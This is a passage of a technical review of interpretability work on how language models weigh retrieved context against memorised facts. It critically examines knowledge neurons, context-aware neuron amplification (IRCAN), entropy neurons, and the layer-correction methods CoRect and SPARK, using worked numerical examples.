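The most direct challenge to the idea of knowledge neurons comes from a small experiment on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) scored the neurons in the model's last FFN on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Largely the same neurons appeared every time. Eight of them each appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was a city, a planet or a chemical symbol. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that Balogh had already identified as general-purpose, about 40 times as many as expected by chance.

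Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer in 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8 percentage points on average across all 20. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Attention has already brought the fact into the residual stream, so removing the neurons lets the fact have more effect on the prediction. On this view, the neurons that integrated gradients identifies have a lot of influence on the answer but don't store facts.

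The result is odd because a positive score is supposed to mean that a neuron helped the right answer. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, in which case the top 20 would include neurons with negative scores, which make the right answer less likely. Dai and colleagues' 20% threshold excludes these neurons. Alternatively, the neurons may interact, so that removing 20 at once has a different effect from what their separate scores suggest. Checking the signs of the scores would take a few minutes and settle much of the disagreement.

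Even if the result holds up, it covers only one layer of a small model. Balogh found no comparable group of neurons in the other 11 layers and accepts earlier evidence that middle FFNs promote correct facts. BERT also seems to differ, since unrelated facts in that model shared almost no knowledge neurons. Still, the retest is a good reason not to assume that a late FFN with a large effect is recalling a fact, which is the assumption behind ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score.

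### Neurons that favour the context

All the experiments above concern recall without a passage. *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapted integrated gradients to knowledge conflicts. It looks for neurons that help a model give the *context's* answer, then amplifies them.

They record each neuron's activation twice, once with the question alone ($v_q$) and once with the context and the question ($v_{cq}$). They then put both in the prompt and move the activation from the first value to the second, adding up the gradients of the context's answer:

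$$\mathrm{Attr} = (v_{cq} - v_q)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + \alpha(v_{cq} - v_q)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 2 when the context is added, and the average gradient for "Taiwan" is 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. A neuron with an activation of 5 both with and without the context scores zero, however much it contributes to the answer. Filtering out neurons that are always active is a clear advantage over measuring the change from zero activation.

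If a neuron makes "Taiwan" less likely and the context reduces its activation, both factors are negative and the score is positive. A memory neuron that the passage partly switches off could therefore count as context-aware, and amplifying it would strengthen "Germany". The score also can't single out neurons that the context activates and that make its answer less likely, because their scores are negative. The entropy neurons in the next section may be neurons of this kind.

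For each example, Shi and colleagues take the 20 highest-scoring neurons. They then keep the 1 to 16 neurons that recur most often across all examples and multiply their weights by a number between 2 and 20. They choose the number of neurons and the multiplier on half of each dataset and test on the other half.

The largest gains came on MemoTrap, where a model must finish a proverb with an unusual word. In one prompt, it must complete "Long absent, soon" with "returned", although the familiar ending is "forgotten". The table shows how often each model gave the requested ending and the familiar one. It also includes context-aware decoding (CAD), which raises the output probabilities of words that the context makes more likely, without changing the network.

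| Model | Requested ending, original (%) | With CAD | With IRCAN | Familiar ending, original (%) | With IRCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 23.2 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 35.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 18.6 |
| Amber 7B | 25.0 | 36.1 | 41.2 | 48.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 | 39.7 | 47.8 | 53.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.1 | 39.2 | 52.2 | 46.7 | 14.3 |

These are large effects for at most 16 neurons, except in Gemma. Combining IRCAN with CAD worked even better in all five models. But the requested word appears in quotation marks in the instruction, so the amplified neurons may only help the model repeat a word it was told to use. Answering from a retrieved passage is harder, because the model must first find the right word.

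The other two datasets are closer to that. They contain multiple-choice questions, each paired with a ChatGPT explanation arguing for a wrong option, and the model is supposed to follow the explanation. The gains varied widely. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B Chat went from 55.0% to 76.1%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model in ParamMute's pilot study, gained only 2.8 points on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, while rewording its prompt to ask for an opinion gained 20 and 16 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that errors in ChatGPT's explanations made the right neurons hard to identify, but IRCAN evidently worked with the same explanations on the smaller Llama 2. Shi and colleagues did not test IRCAN on retrieved documents.

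As a control, amplifying the same number of random neurons changed accuracy little, as did erasing random neurons. This rules out the possibility that any small disturbance would have the same effect, but the control is weak because most neurons contribute little even when amplified. Amplifying neurons that score equally high under the ordinary, zero-based method would show whether comparing activations with and without the context matters. Erasing the context-aware neurons gave substantially lower accuracy than amplifying them, but comparing erasure with the unmodified model would be more useful, because it would show whether the model normally needs these neurons.

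Some of the side effects are serious, though the paper describes them as rare. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test on which ParamMute also did badly, Llama 3 8B fell from 50.7% to 36.9% and Llama 2 13B from 23.1% to 12.4%. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 8 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The amplification is permanent, like ParamMute's suppression, so it also affects prompts that involve no conflict.

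### Strong memory and weak context

ParamMute attributes unfaithful answers to layers that contribute too much memory, while IRCAN attributes them to context-processing neurons that contribute too little. The success of either method is not evidence for its explanation. Suppose that context neurons add to the score of "Taiwan", memory neurons add to the score of "Germany", and the higher score wins. If "Germany" is winning, either strengthening the context neurons enough or weakening the memory neurons enough would change the answer to "Taiwan", whichever explanation is right.

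| Case | "Taiwan" from context | "Germany" from memory | Answer | If we double the context part | If we halve the memory part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 | Taiwan | 8 against 3 | 4 against 1.5 |
| Memory too strong | 4 | 5 | Germany | 8 against 5 | 4 against 2.5 |
| Context too weak | 2 | 3 | Germany | 4 against 3 | 2 against 1.5 |

Doubling the context's contribution or halving memory's corrects both kinds of error, so neither intervention shows which contribution was abnormal. To find out, one would have to measure both contributions before intervening, and compare conflicts in which the model follows the context with conflicts in which it doesn't. If memory's contribution were about the same in both sets of conflicts but the context's were lower in the unfaithful set, weak use of the context would be the better explanation. Integrated gradients could measure both contributions,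 with "Germany" as the target word for one and "Taiwan" for the other. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### Neurons for relevant and irrelevant documents

In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply IRCAN's scoring to real retrieved documents in a method called NeuRIT, but they address a different problem. They wanted a model to extract useful evidence from mixed search results and ignore irrelevant documents, whether or not the documents contradict the model's memory.

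They took 389 questions from HotpotQA, paired each with the top-ranked document and with an irrelevant one, and asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge, with a yes or no, whether a proposed answer followed from the document. They scored neurons separately for the two kinds of document and kept those that recurred most often, which left 100 neurons for relevant documents, 100 for irrelevant ones and 30 shared by both. A relevant document presumably calls for "yes" and an irrelevant one for "no", so some of these neurons may simply promote one of the two words and have little to do with how the model processes documents.

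The two kinds of document also involved mostly the same neurons. Before the final selection, there were 7,380 candidates for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 in common. These numbers fit poorly with the procedure in the paper. Twenty neurons for each of 389 questions makes 7,780 selections. If 7,380 of those are different neurons, hardly any neuron recurs across questions, yet the paper gives a recurrence threshold of 130. The researchers probably kept many more than 20 neurons per question.

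The location of the neurons depends on the model:

| Model | Neurons for relevant documents | Neurons for irrelevant documents | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Middle, peak near layer 15 | Late, especially 29–31 | Late, especially 29–31 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 16–17 and 29–31 | 15–18, 20 and 29–31 | Mainly 29–31 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) | Mostly after 27, up to 47 | Upper layers, peak at 32–33 | 28–31 and 43–47 |

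Only Llama 3 has a clear separation between neurons for relevant documents, in the middle layers, and neurons for irrelevant ones, in the late layers. In Mistral, both groups occupy much the same layers, and in Qwen both are in the upper part of the network. Llama 3's two clusters lie on either side of roughly layers 19 to 27, the range that ParamMute's appendix gives for its selected layers. This doesn't independently support ParamMute's choice of layers, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the two methods measure different things.

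Lee and colleagues used the neurons to decide which parts of the model to train. In one stage, they trained only the neurons for irrelevant documents, teaching the model to output nothing when all its documents were irrelevant. In the next, they trained all 230 neurons and the whole of the three layers with the most irrelevant-document and shared neurons. The training material here was a set of summaries in which GPT-4.1 mini had kept only the relevant information. Average accuracy on five question-answering datasets shows which parts mattered:

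| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 62.08 |
| Selected neurons only, both stages | 61.77 |
| Ordinary LoRA training on the same summaries | 62.33 |
| Three layers chosen using random neurons | 63.73 |
| Selected layers, without neuron training in the second stage | 68.20 |
| Full method | 68.46 |

Training only the selected neurons left the model slightly worse than before. Nearly all of the improvement came from training three whole layers, and the separate neuron updates in the second stage added 0.26 points. Lee and colleagues argue that the neurons are still useful for choosing which layers to train, since layers chosen using random neurons did much worse. But in Llama 3 the method selects layers 29 to 31, which are the last three if the numbering starts at zero. If so, simply training the last three layers would amount to the same choice without attribution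 scores. Comparing the method with other fixed sets of three layers would show how much the scores contribute.

The method also raised accuracy when the retrieved documents did not contain the answer, from 20.4% to 25.8% on Natural Questions, with similar rises on two other datasets. In these cases, the model most likely answered correctly from memory rather than from the documents. Answering from memory is useful when search results are irrelevant, but ParamMute tries to suppress it.

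## Entropy neurons: units that reduce copying from the context

The context-aware neurons in the previous section make the passage's answer more likely. *Entropy neurons*, a small group in a model's last FFN, may make it less likely when the model is about to repeat something from its prompt. They change how spread out the next-word probabilities are but barely change how the words rank by probability. Entropy is the usual measure of this spread, and is zero when one word has all the probability.

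The term comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which describes a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model. The neuron's output vector was among the longest in the network, yet the neuron changed the relative scores of words less than any other. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a long vector with no use should shrink. Raising the neuron's activation flattened the predictions, increasing their entropy, and left the rank of the correct next word mostly unchanged, although in some cases the entropy fell instead.

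### Acting through the final normalisation

Just before the output matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream $x$ into word scores, the model normalises the stream. Leaving out the learned parameters of this step, the scores are

$$W_U\,\frac{x - \bar{x}}{s(x)}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$. Suppose a neuron adds a long vector in a direction to which $W_U$ hardly responds. The vector itself contributes almost nothing to the scores, but it increases $s(x)$, so every score shrinks by the same factor.

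Here is an invented example in which the neuron doubles $s(x)$:

| Word | Score without the neuron | Probability | Score with it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Germany | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| France | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83, and "Taiwan" stays in first place.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether entropy neurons work this way. They set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding $s(x)$ at its original value. For randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, fixing $s(x)$ removed about 80% of the effect. In Pythia and Gemma models it removed only 30–40%, so those neurons must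 produce much of their effect in some other way.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides another check by removing the normalisation from GPT-2 Medium altogether. In the resulting model, suppressing the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The effect was already much smaller in a comparison model that had the same kind of extra training but kept its normalisation, so the training probably explains part of the change.

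### Selecting the neurons

Researchers can look for entropy neurons using only the weights. If $w$ is a neuron's output vector and $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $t$, the first measure is the variance, over the whole vocabulary, of the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

A low value means that the neuron pushes all words up or down by similar amounts, which leaves their probabilities nearly unchanged. The second measure uses the *effective null space*, the set of directions to which $W_U$ responds least. A singular value decomposition of $W_U$ finds these directions, and if the columns of $V_0$ are the directions, then

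$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w\|}{\|w\|}$$

is 1 for a vector that lies entirely in the null space and 0 for one entirely outside it. In Llama 3 8B, the null space has 96 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a vector pointing in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.15. Even a high $\rho$ can leave a good deal outside, because the two parts combine like the sides of a right triangle. At $\rho = 0.9$, the part outside still has 44% of the vector's length.

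### Why repeated text matters

*Induction heads* are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and look at the word after it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase in the same way. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model became much more certain and one entropy neuron became much more active. Limiting this neuron's activation to its average during the original passage cut the entropy by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% on naturally repeated phrases.

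Disabling the main induction head substantially lowered the neuron's activation, so the head's output influences the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging, in which the neuron makes correct predictions slightly less confident but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Models can also copy from a retrieved passage, so the same neurons could plausibly affect knowledge conflicts.

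### Testing the neurons on knowledge conflicts

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models. Each prompt contains a statement that contradicts the model's memory, then repeats it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The prompts resemble retrieval only loosely, because the model just has to complete a repeated sentence.

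The group had developed these prompts a year earlier, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024). They took subjects and relations from ParaRel, a collection of facts, and recorded each model's closed-book answer, whether or not it was correct. They then chose three replacement answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They dropped facts whose subject reveals the answer, such as the location of Princeton University Press.

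An answer is contextual if it matches the replacement, parametric if it matches the closed-book answer, and "not defined" (neither) otherwise. Answers in the last class can still come from the model's memory. Llama 3 was told that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan and answered "Burns", the actual county seat in Oregon. The recorded closed-book answer was "Oregon", so "Burns" counts as neither, although it can't have come from the prompt.

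To remove the entropy neurons, Tighidet and colleagues fixed each one's activation at its average over these prompts. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons, each with as many neurons as the entropy set. The counts below, except for Phi-1.5, are calculated from the shares in the paper:

| Model | Neurons removed | Answers that changed class | Percentile among random sets |
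|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 9 | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 12 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 0.5% | 91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 0.5% | 99 |

Entropy neurons usually changed more answers than random neurons did, but at least 99 answers in 100 stayed in the same class. The paper concludes that the effect is consistently in the top 1% of the control distribution across models, which overstates the results for Mistral and Pythia. In Mistral, about nine in 100 random sets changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons did.

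The controls match the number of neurons but not the size of the disturbance. This could exaggerate the result in GPT-2, where entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors. In Llama 3, the selected neurons have shorter vectors than most, so the mismatch might understate the result instead. But short vectors make it less clear that these neurons noticeably affect the normalisation. Tighidet and colleagues selected them by LogitVar and $\rho$ alone and don't report how removing them changed the entropy.

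The choice of average may also have made the effect look smaller than it is. Every prompt in the set repeats a sentence, so if entropy neurons respond to repetition, their average activation already includes much of that response. An average taken from ordinary text without repeated sentences would remove the response better.

### More memory, or more answers of neither kind?

If entropy neurons hold back copying in favour of memory, removing them should turn parametric answers into contextual ones. Tighidet and colleagues give three such examples from Phi-1.5. In one, the prompt says that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and the model's answer changes from "English" to "Japanese". These cases are rare, though. The next table shows the percentage of answers in each original class that moved to another one, with the average for random sets in brackets:

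| Model | Neither → context | Neither → memory | Memory → context | Context → memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.0 (1.2) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 (0.0) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 1.1 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 1.4 (0.4) | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 3.1 (0.1) | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.4 (0.0) |

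In every model except Mistral, the answers that became contextual after removing entropy neurons were mainly ones that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, removing entropy neurons switched fewer answers from memory to context than removing random neurons did. So where these neurons do reduce copying, the model usually gives some third answer, not the remembered one. Only Mistral fits the paper's opening diagram, in which the neurons suppress "Italy" in favour of "France".

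Some of these percentages probably come from very few answers. The Llama 3 figures for answers of neither kind (6.2% to context, 3.1% to memory, 90.6% unchanged) match 2, 1 and 29 answers out of 32. They also match multiples of those counts, such as 4, 2 and 58 out of 64, but this class can make up at most about 2% of all Llama 3 answers, because only 0.5% of those answers changed.

This affects the main conclusion because the models answered mostly from the context. In Llama 3, removing the neurons can have turned at most about 0.2% of all answers into contextual ones, while 0.4% of the contextual answers, a much larger group than the rest, became parametric. The total number of contextual answers must have fallen, whereas it should have risen if the neurons inhibit copying. The paper's measure of conversion to the context doesn't capture this drop because it counts only answers that weren't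 contextual before the removal.

The same calculation shows a clear rise in copying for GPT-2, about 0.3% of all answers, and probably a smaller one for Mistral. For Phi-1.5 and Pythia, the gains and losses are too similar to tell whether copying rose or fell overall. I therefore accept that entropy neurons reduce copying in GPT-2 and, tentatively, in Mistral, but not yet in Llama 3, the model closest to the one in ParamMute's pilot study.

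### Can flattening change an answer?

An entropy neuron that only divided every score by the same number couldn't have changed any of Llama 3's answers. The experiment used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring word, and the division doesn't change which word that is. In models with GPT-2's kind of normalisation, a learned bias added after the division could change the choice when scores are close, but Llama's normalisation has no such bias. The changes in Llama 3's answers must therefore come from the neurons' remaining direct effects on individual words. Repeating the experiment with $s(x)$ held fixed would show how much the flattening contributes in the other models.

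Tighidet and colleagues also tried fixing the activations at other values, and this made an enormous difference:

| Model | Mean | Median | Most common value | Low extreme | High extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.8% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
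| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.5% |

The extremes are three standard deviations from the mean, or the lowest or highest observed activation if that is closer to the mean. At the high extreme, nearly all of Llama 3's answers changed class, which flattening alone could not do. At the median, only 0.1% changed, and about 16 in 100 random sets changed at least as many. Phi-1.5 is the only model in which the effect is both stable and consistently larger than for most random sets. The 93.8% for GPT-2 is hard to explain, since fixing neurons at their most common value should disturb the network very little.

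### Influence without memory

Entropy neurons are unlikely to store facts, whatever their exact effect. The same dozen neurons in Phi-1.5 affected the answers to a question about Kentucky's language and one about the maker of Mac OS X Panther. Each neuron has a single fixed output vector, which lies mostly in directions that hardly distinguish one word from another, so it couldn't supply "English" for one question and "Apple" for the other. A neuron can therefore influence an unfaithful answer without storing it.

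Several measures from earlier sections would still link such a neuron to memory. In the invented example above, the neuron raises the probability of "Germany" from 11.7% to 24.5%, so integrated gradients from zero would give it an attribution score of 0.13 for "Germany". Its score for "Taiwan" would be −0.20, so IRCAN's search for context-aware neurons would not select it. If it were the only active neuron in its FFN, ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score for that FFN would be 0.03, even though the FFN had recalled nothing.

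ParamMute's λ test has a similar weakness. Suppressing the example neuron raises the loss on "Germany" by 0.74 and lowers the loss on "Taiwan" by 0.26. The more favourable of ParamMute's two accounts of the test describes the same pattern, but here it appears without any loss of memory. The selected FFNs are earlier in the network, but their outputs also reach the final normalisation, so suppressing them could sharpen the predictions in the same way. Recording the entropy at each λ would show whether this happens. Sharpening wouldn't explain why suppression alone raised ParamMute's context recall by 5 points, at least under greedy decoding, because the output changes only if a different word becomes the most likely.

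The choice between context and memory also seems to be largely settled before the last layer. In their 2024 experiments, Tighidet and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be contextual or parametric, and tested them on relation types absent from the training data. The best result was 87%, against 50% for guessing, at layer 15 of 24 in Pythia 1.4B. FFN activations predicted the choice better than attention outputs did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that entropy neurons mostly adjust a preference already present in the residual stream that reaches them.

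## CoRect and SPARK: choosing layers for each question

ParamMute switches off the same eight FFNs for every prompt, including prompts where the model would have followed the passage anyway. Two methods from 2026 instead choose which FFNs to adjust as the model answers. CoRect, from February, looks for FFNs that lower the score of the passage's answer and cancels that part of their output. SPARK, from June, trains a small controller that turns each FFN up or down for each word the model generates.

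### An answer that leads and then loses

To motivate CoRect, its developers tracked the rank of the context's answer through the layers in 500 knowledge conflicts built on Natural Questions, much as the logit lens would. In 282 conflicts, the context's answer ranked first at some layer but later lost the lead, 154 times in the middle layers and 128 times at the last layer. In the other 218, it either never led or kept its lead to the end. The developers call losing the lead *parametric suppression* and attribute it to deep FFNs that overwrite information from the context with memorised answers.

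The count shows that the model had often found the passage's answer. But a fall in rank doesn't mean that anything suppressed the answer. "Taiwan" can drop to second place with its own score unchanged if the score for "Germany" rises enough. The word that overtakes it also needn't be the memorised answer. A model about to write "The US fought Taiwan" has to rank "The" first at the last layer, which would look like a loss even though the answer is faithful. Counting how many of the 128 last-layer losses were to the closed-book answer would separate losses to memory from cases like this.

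A fall in rank also doesn't show that an FFN caused it, because each layer has an attention block too. In this invented example, the scores are the same at the start and end of the layer, but a different block displaces "Taiwan" in each row:

| Block responsible | Taiwan, Germany at the start | After attention | After the FFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6, 4 | 3.5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| FFN | 6, 4 | 6.5, 4 | 4, 5 |

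In the first row, the FFN raises the score of "Taiwan" a little. You can't tell the rows apart by reading the ranks once per layer, but you could by reading them between the two blocks, as ReDeEP does.

Attention could plausibly be the cause, because some heads lower the score of words already in the prompt. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this behaviour in detail. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports heads of this kind in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads attend to a repeated name, and their direct contributions to that name's score are −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27, respectively. The repeated name is the wrong answer in that task, so lowering its score helps the model answer correctly. If a similar head attended to "Taiwan" in a retrieved passage, it could lower the right answer's score in the same way.

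*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) repeats ReDeEP's two explanations for lost context: attention heads fail to retain it, or FFNs overwrite it. Either could produce CoRect's 282 cases. Experiments like those in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) could distinguish them. One removes FFNs, and another blocks attention to the retrieved text up to a chosen layer.

CoRect also describes a causal test, adapted from causal tracing. The test restores the subject's original state at one layer at a time, and counts a layer as interfering if this makes the target answer less probable. However, the restored state is the whole residual stream at that layer, which contains the output of every earlier attention block as well as every earlier FFN. Restoring the subject also gives the model back what it needs to recall the memorised answer, so we would expect some layers to count as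 interfering whichever component does the recalling.

### Cancelling one direction

CoRect first has to infer the context's answer, which it is not given. It runs the model with and without the context and looks for a word that the context makes much more likely. Suppose adding the passage raises the score of "Taiwan" from 1 to 6 and lowers the score of "Germany" from 8 to 7. "Germany" still has the higher score, but CoRect chooses "Taiwan" as the target because its score rose by 5 points. CoRect also considers how much the model attends to different parts of the passage.

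It then checks each FFN in the last few layers. If $u$ is the FFN's output and $w$ is the target word's vector in the output matrix, the dot product $u \cdot w$ is the FFN's direct contribution to the target's score. When this is negative, CoRect removes the part of $u$ that points against $w$:

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

This is a better measure than ParamMute's activation ratio or ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score because its sign shows whether an FFN strengthens or weakens the context's answer. An FFN that strengthens that answer is left unchanged, however active it is.

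As an example of the projection, let the vector for "Taiwan" be (1, 2) and the FFN's output be (2, −2). Their dot product is 2 − 4 = −2, so the FFN lowers the score of "Taiwan" by 2. The squared length of (1, 2) is 5, and −2/5 is −0.4, so the part to remove is −0.4 × (1, 2), or (−0.4, −0.8). Subtracting this gives a corrected output of (2.4, −1.2), whose dot product with (1, 2) is zero.

To see what happens to the answer, let the vector for "Germany" be (2, 0) and the stream before the FFN be (0.5, 3), which gives "Taiwan" 6.5 and "Germany" 1. The table adds two other FFNs for comparison:

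| FFN output | Taiwan, Germany without correction | Does CoRect mark it? | Taiwan, Germany with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 4.5, 5 | Yes | 6.5, 5.8 |
| (3, −2.5) | 4.5, 7 | Yes | 6.5, 7.8 |
| (4, −2) | 6.5, 9 | No | 6.5, 9 |

The correction recovers "Taiwan" as the answer only in the first row. In the second, it restores the score of "Taiwan" but doesn't remove the FFN's support for "Germany". It also adds 0.8 to the score of "Germany", because the two word vectors point partly in the same direction. The third row is the most natural picture of an FFN recalling a fact: the FFN overrides the passage purely by promoting the memorised answer. CoRect targets parametric suppression, so it doesn't mark this FFN.

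The arithmetic also assumes that later layers pass the change on unaltered. CoRect makes this assumption explicitly in its derivation. It is most plausible near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

As with ParamMute and IRCAN, a successful correction is only weak evidence about the cause. Removing (−0.4, −0.8) from the FFN's output is the same as adding (0.4, 0.8) to the residual stream, which raises the score of "Taiwan" no matter what lowered it. A good control would add vectors of the same size and direction at layers where CoRect marks no FFN. If these worked equally well, the choice of layers would not matter.

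A right answer also doesn't always mean that CoRect chose the right target. For a question about who won the fifth season of a cooking show, the model wrote "Lance Green" when it output the target words directly. When CoRect corrected the hidden states instead, the model wrote "Amber Brauner", the passage's answer. The target apparently pointed to the wrong person, but the correction was mild enough for the model to recover.

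### CoRect's own results

The developers tested four models on six datasets. One of these, NQ-Swap, uses passages with substituted answers like Longpre and colleagues' Taiwan example, so it is the most direct test of a conflict. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. It includes context-aware decoding (CAD), which also compares runs with and without the context:

| Model | NQ-Swap, unmodified | CAD | CoRect | Six-dataset average, unmodified | CAD | CoRect |
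|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.3 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 40.1 | 50.8 | 53.5 |

CoRect greatly improves on the unmodified models on NQ-Swap, but CAD achieves most of the same gain without modifying any layers. CAD does slightly better than CoRect in Llama 3 8B, and CoRect is clearly ahead only in Mistral. Both methods compare runs with and without the context, so this comparison is probably responsible for most of the improvement on conflicts.

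CoRect's advantage is larger on questions without a deliberate conflict. On ordinary Natural Questions, CAD lowers Mistral's score from 46.3% to 33.5%, whereas CoRect raises it to 56.3%. CoRect also improved all four models on TabMWP, a set of arithmetic word problems about tables, including gains of 5 points for Llama 3 8B and 11 for Qwen. ParamMute's performance, by contrast, collapsed on GSM8K, presumably because it sets an FFN's whole output to zero, whereas CoRect removes one direction and leaves most of the computation intact.

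When Llama 3 8B summarised BBC articles from the XSum dataset, an automatic measure of agreement with the source rose from 77.7 to 83.3. On TofuEval it rose from 43.7 to 69.5, though that test used only 300 examples.

CoRect's best settings don't match the original diagnosis well. On Natural Questions, CoRect worked best when it covered the last ten layers, which are layers 23 to 32 in Llama 3 8B, and slightly worse when it covered more. More than half of the 282 reversals happened in the middle layers, so for many of them the correction probably comes after the context's answer has already lost its lead. It may still work, because raising the answer's score in late layers can make up for an earlier loss. In that case, CoRect corrects different layers from the ones that displaced the answer. Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch between where a fact is stored and where editing works.

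### SPARK's adjustable FFNs

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, first titled SHIFT, go further in abandoning fixed layers. Five of the eight authors also worked on ParamMute. They argue that knowledge is hard to locate in a model's weights, and that changing the weights or components where it seems to be can damage other abilities. They also point out that a conflict doesn't always call for relying less on memory. If the search system returns a useless passage, the model's memory may be the only source of a correct answer, and a layer that is switched off for every prompt can't supply that answer. Attention heads may have a similar problem, since *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that some switch between favouring context and favouring memory when the conflict changes slightly.

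SPARK gives every FFN its own multiplier, which depends on the residual stream $h$ that reaches the layer:

$$\alpha = 2\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The formula for $h_{\text{next}}$ leaves out attention. Each layer has its own learned vector $w$ and number $b$, which start at zero, so every multiplier is initially 1 and the model is unchanged. If $w \cdot h + b$ is −1.1 for one prompt after training, σ is 0.25 and the FFN contributes half its usual output. If it is 1.1 for another prompt, σ is 0.75 and the FFN contributes 1.5 times its usual output. The multiplier always stays between 0 and 2.

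SPARK adds few parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors $w$ contain about 131,000 weights in total, or 0.0016% of the model. But like ParamMute, SPARK scales all of an FFN's neurons together, so it can't weaken a neuron that supports "Germany" without also weakening another in the same FFN that supports "Taiwan".

### A reward for correct answers

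Li and colleagues train the multipliers by reinforcement learning and keep the rest of the network frozen. For each prompt, the model samples four answers. An answer in the required format earns 1 point, or 0.5 if the answer field is empty, and a match with the reference answer earns another point. The training method, GRPO, then makes answers with above-average scores more likely. With scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, for example, the average is 1.125, so GRPO reinforces only the first answer. Two penalties discourage large changes to the model's behaviour and to the multipliers.

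Li and colleagues call the point for matching the reference answer the faithfulness reward, but it doesn't always reward faithfulness. The reference is the passage's answer when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, but the remembered answer when the reverse is true. In the Taiwan example, SPARK would be rewarded for "Germany". In line with this, Li and colleagues use the prompt to warn the model that the background information may be incorrect and tell it to judge which source to believe. This goal is sensible for a product but differs from ParamMute's, and an improvement in SPARK's score may come from more answers that disregard the context.

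The two kinds of training example are almost equally common. For Qwen3-8B, 7,216 examples require the passage's answer and 7,049 require the remembered one.

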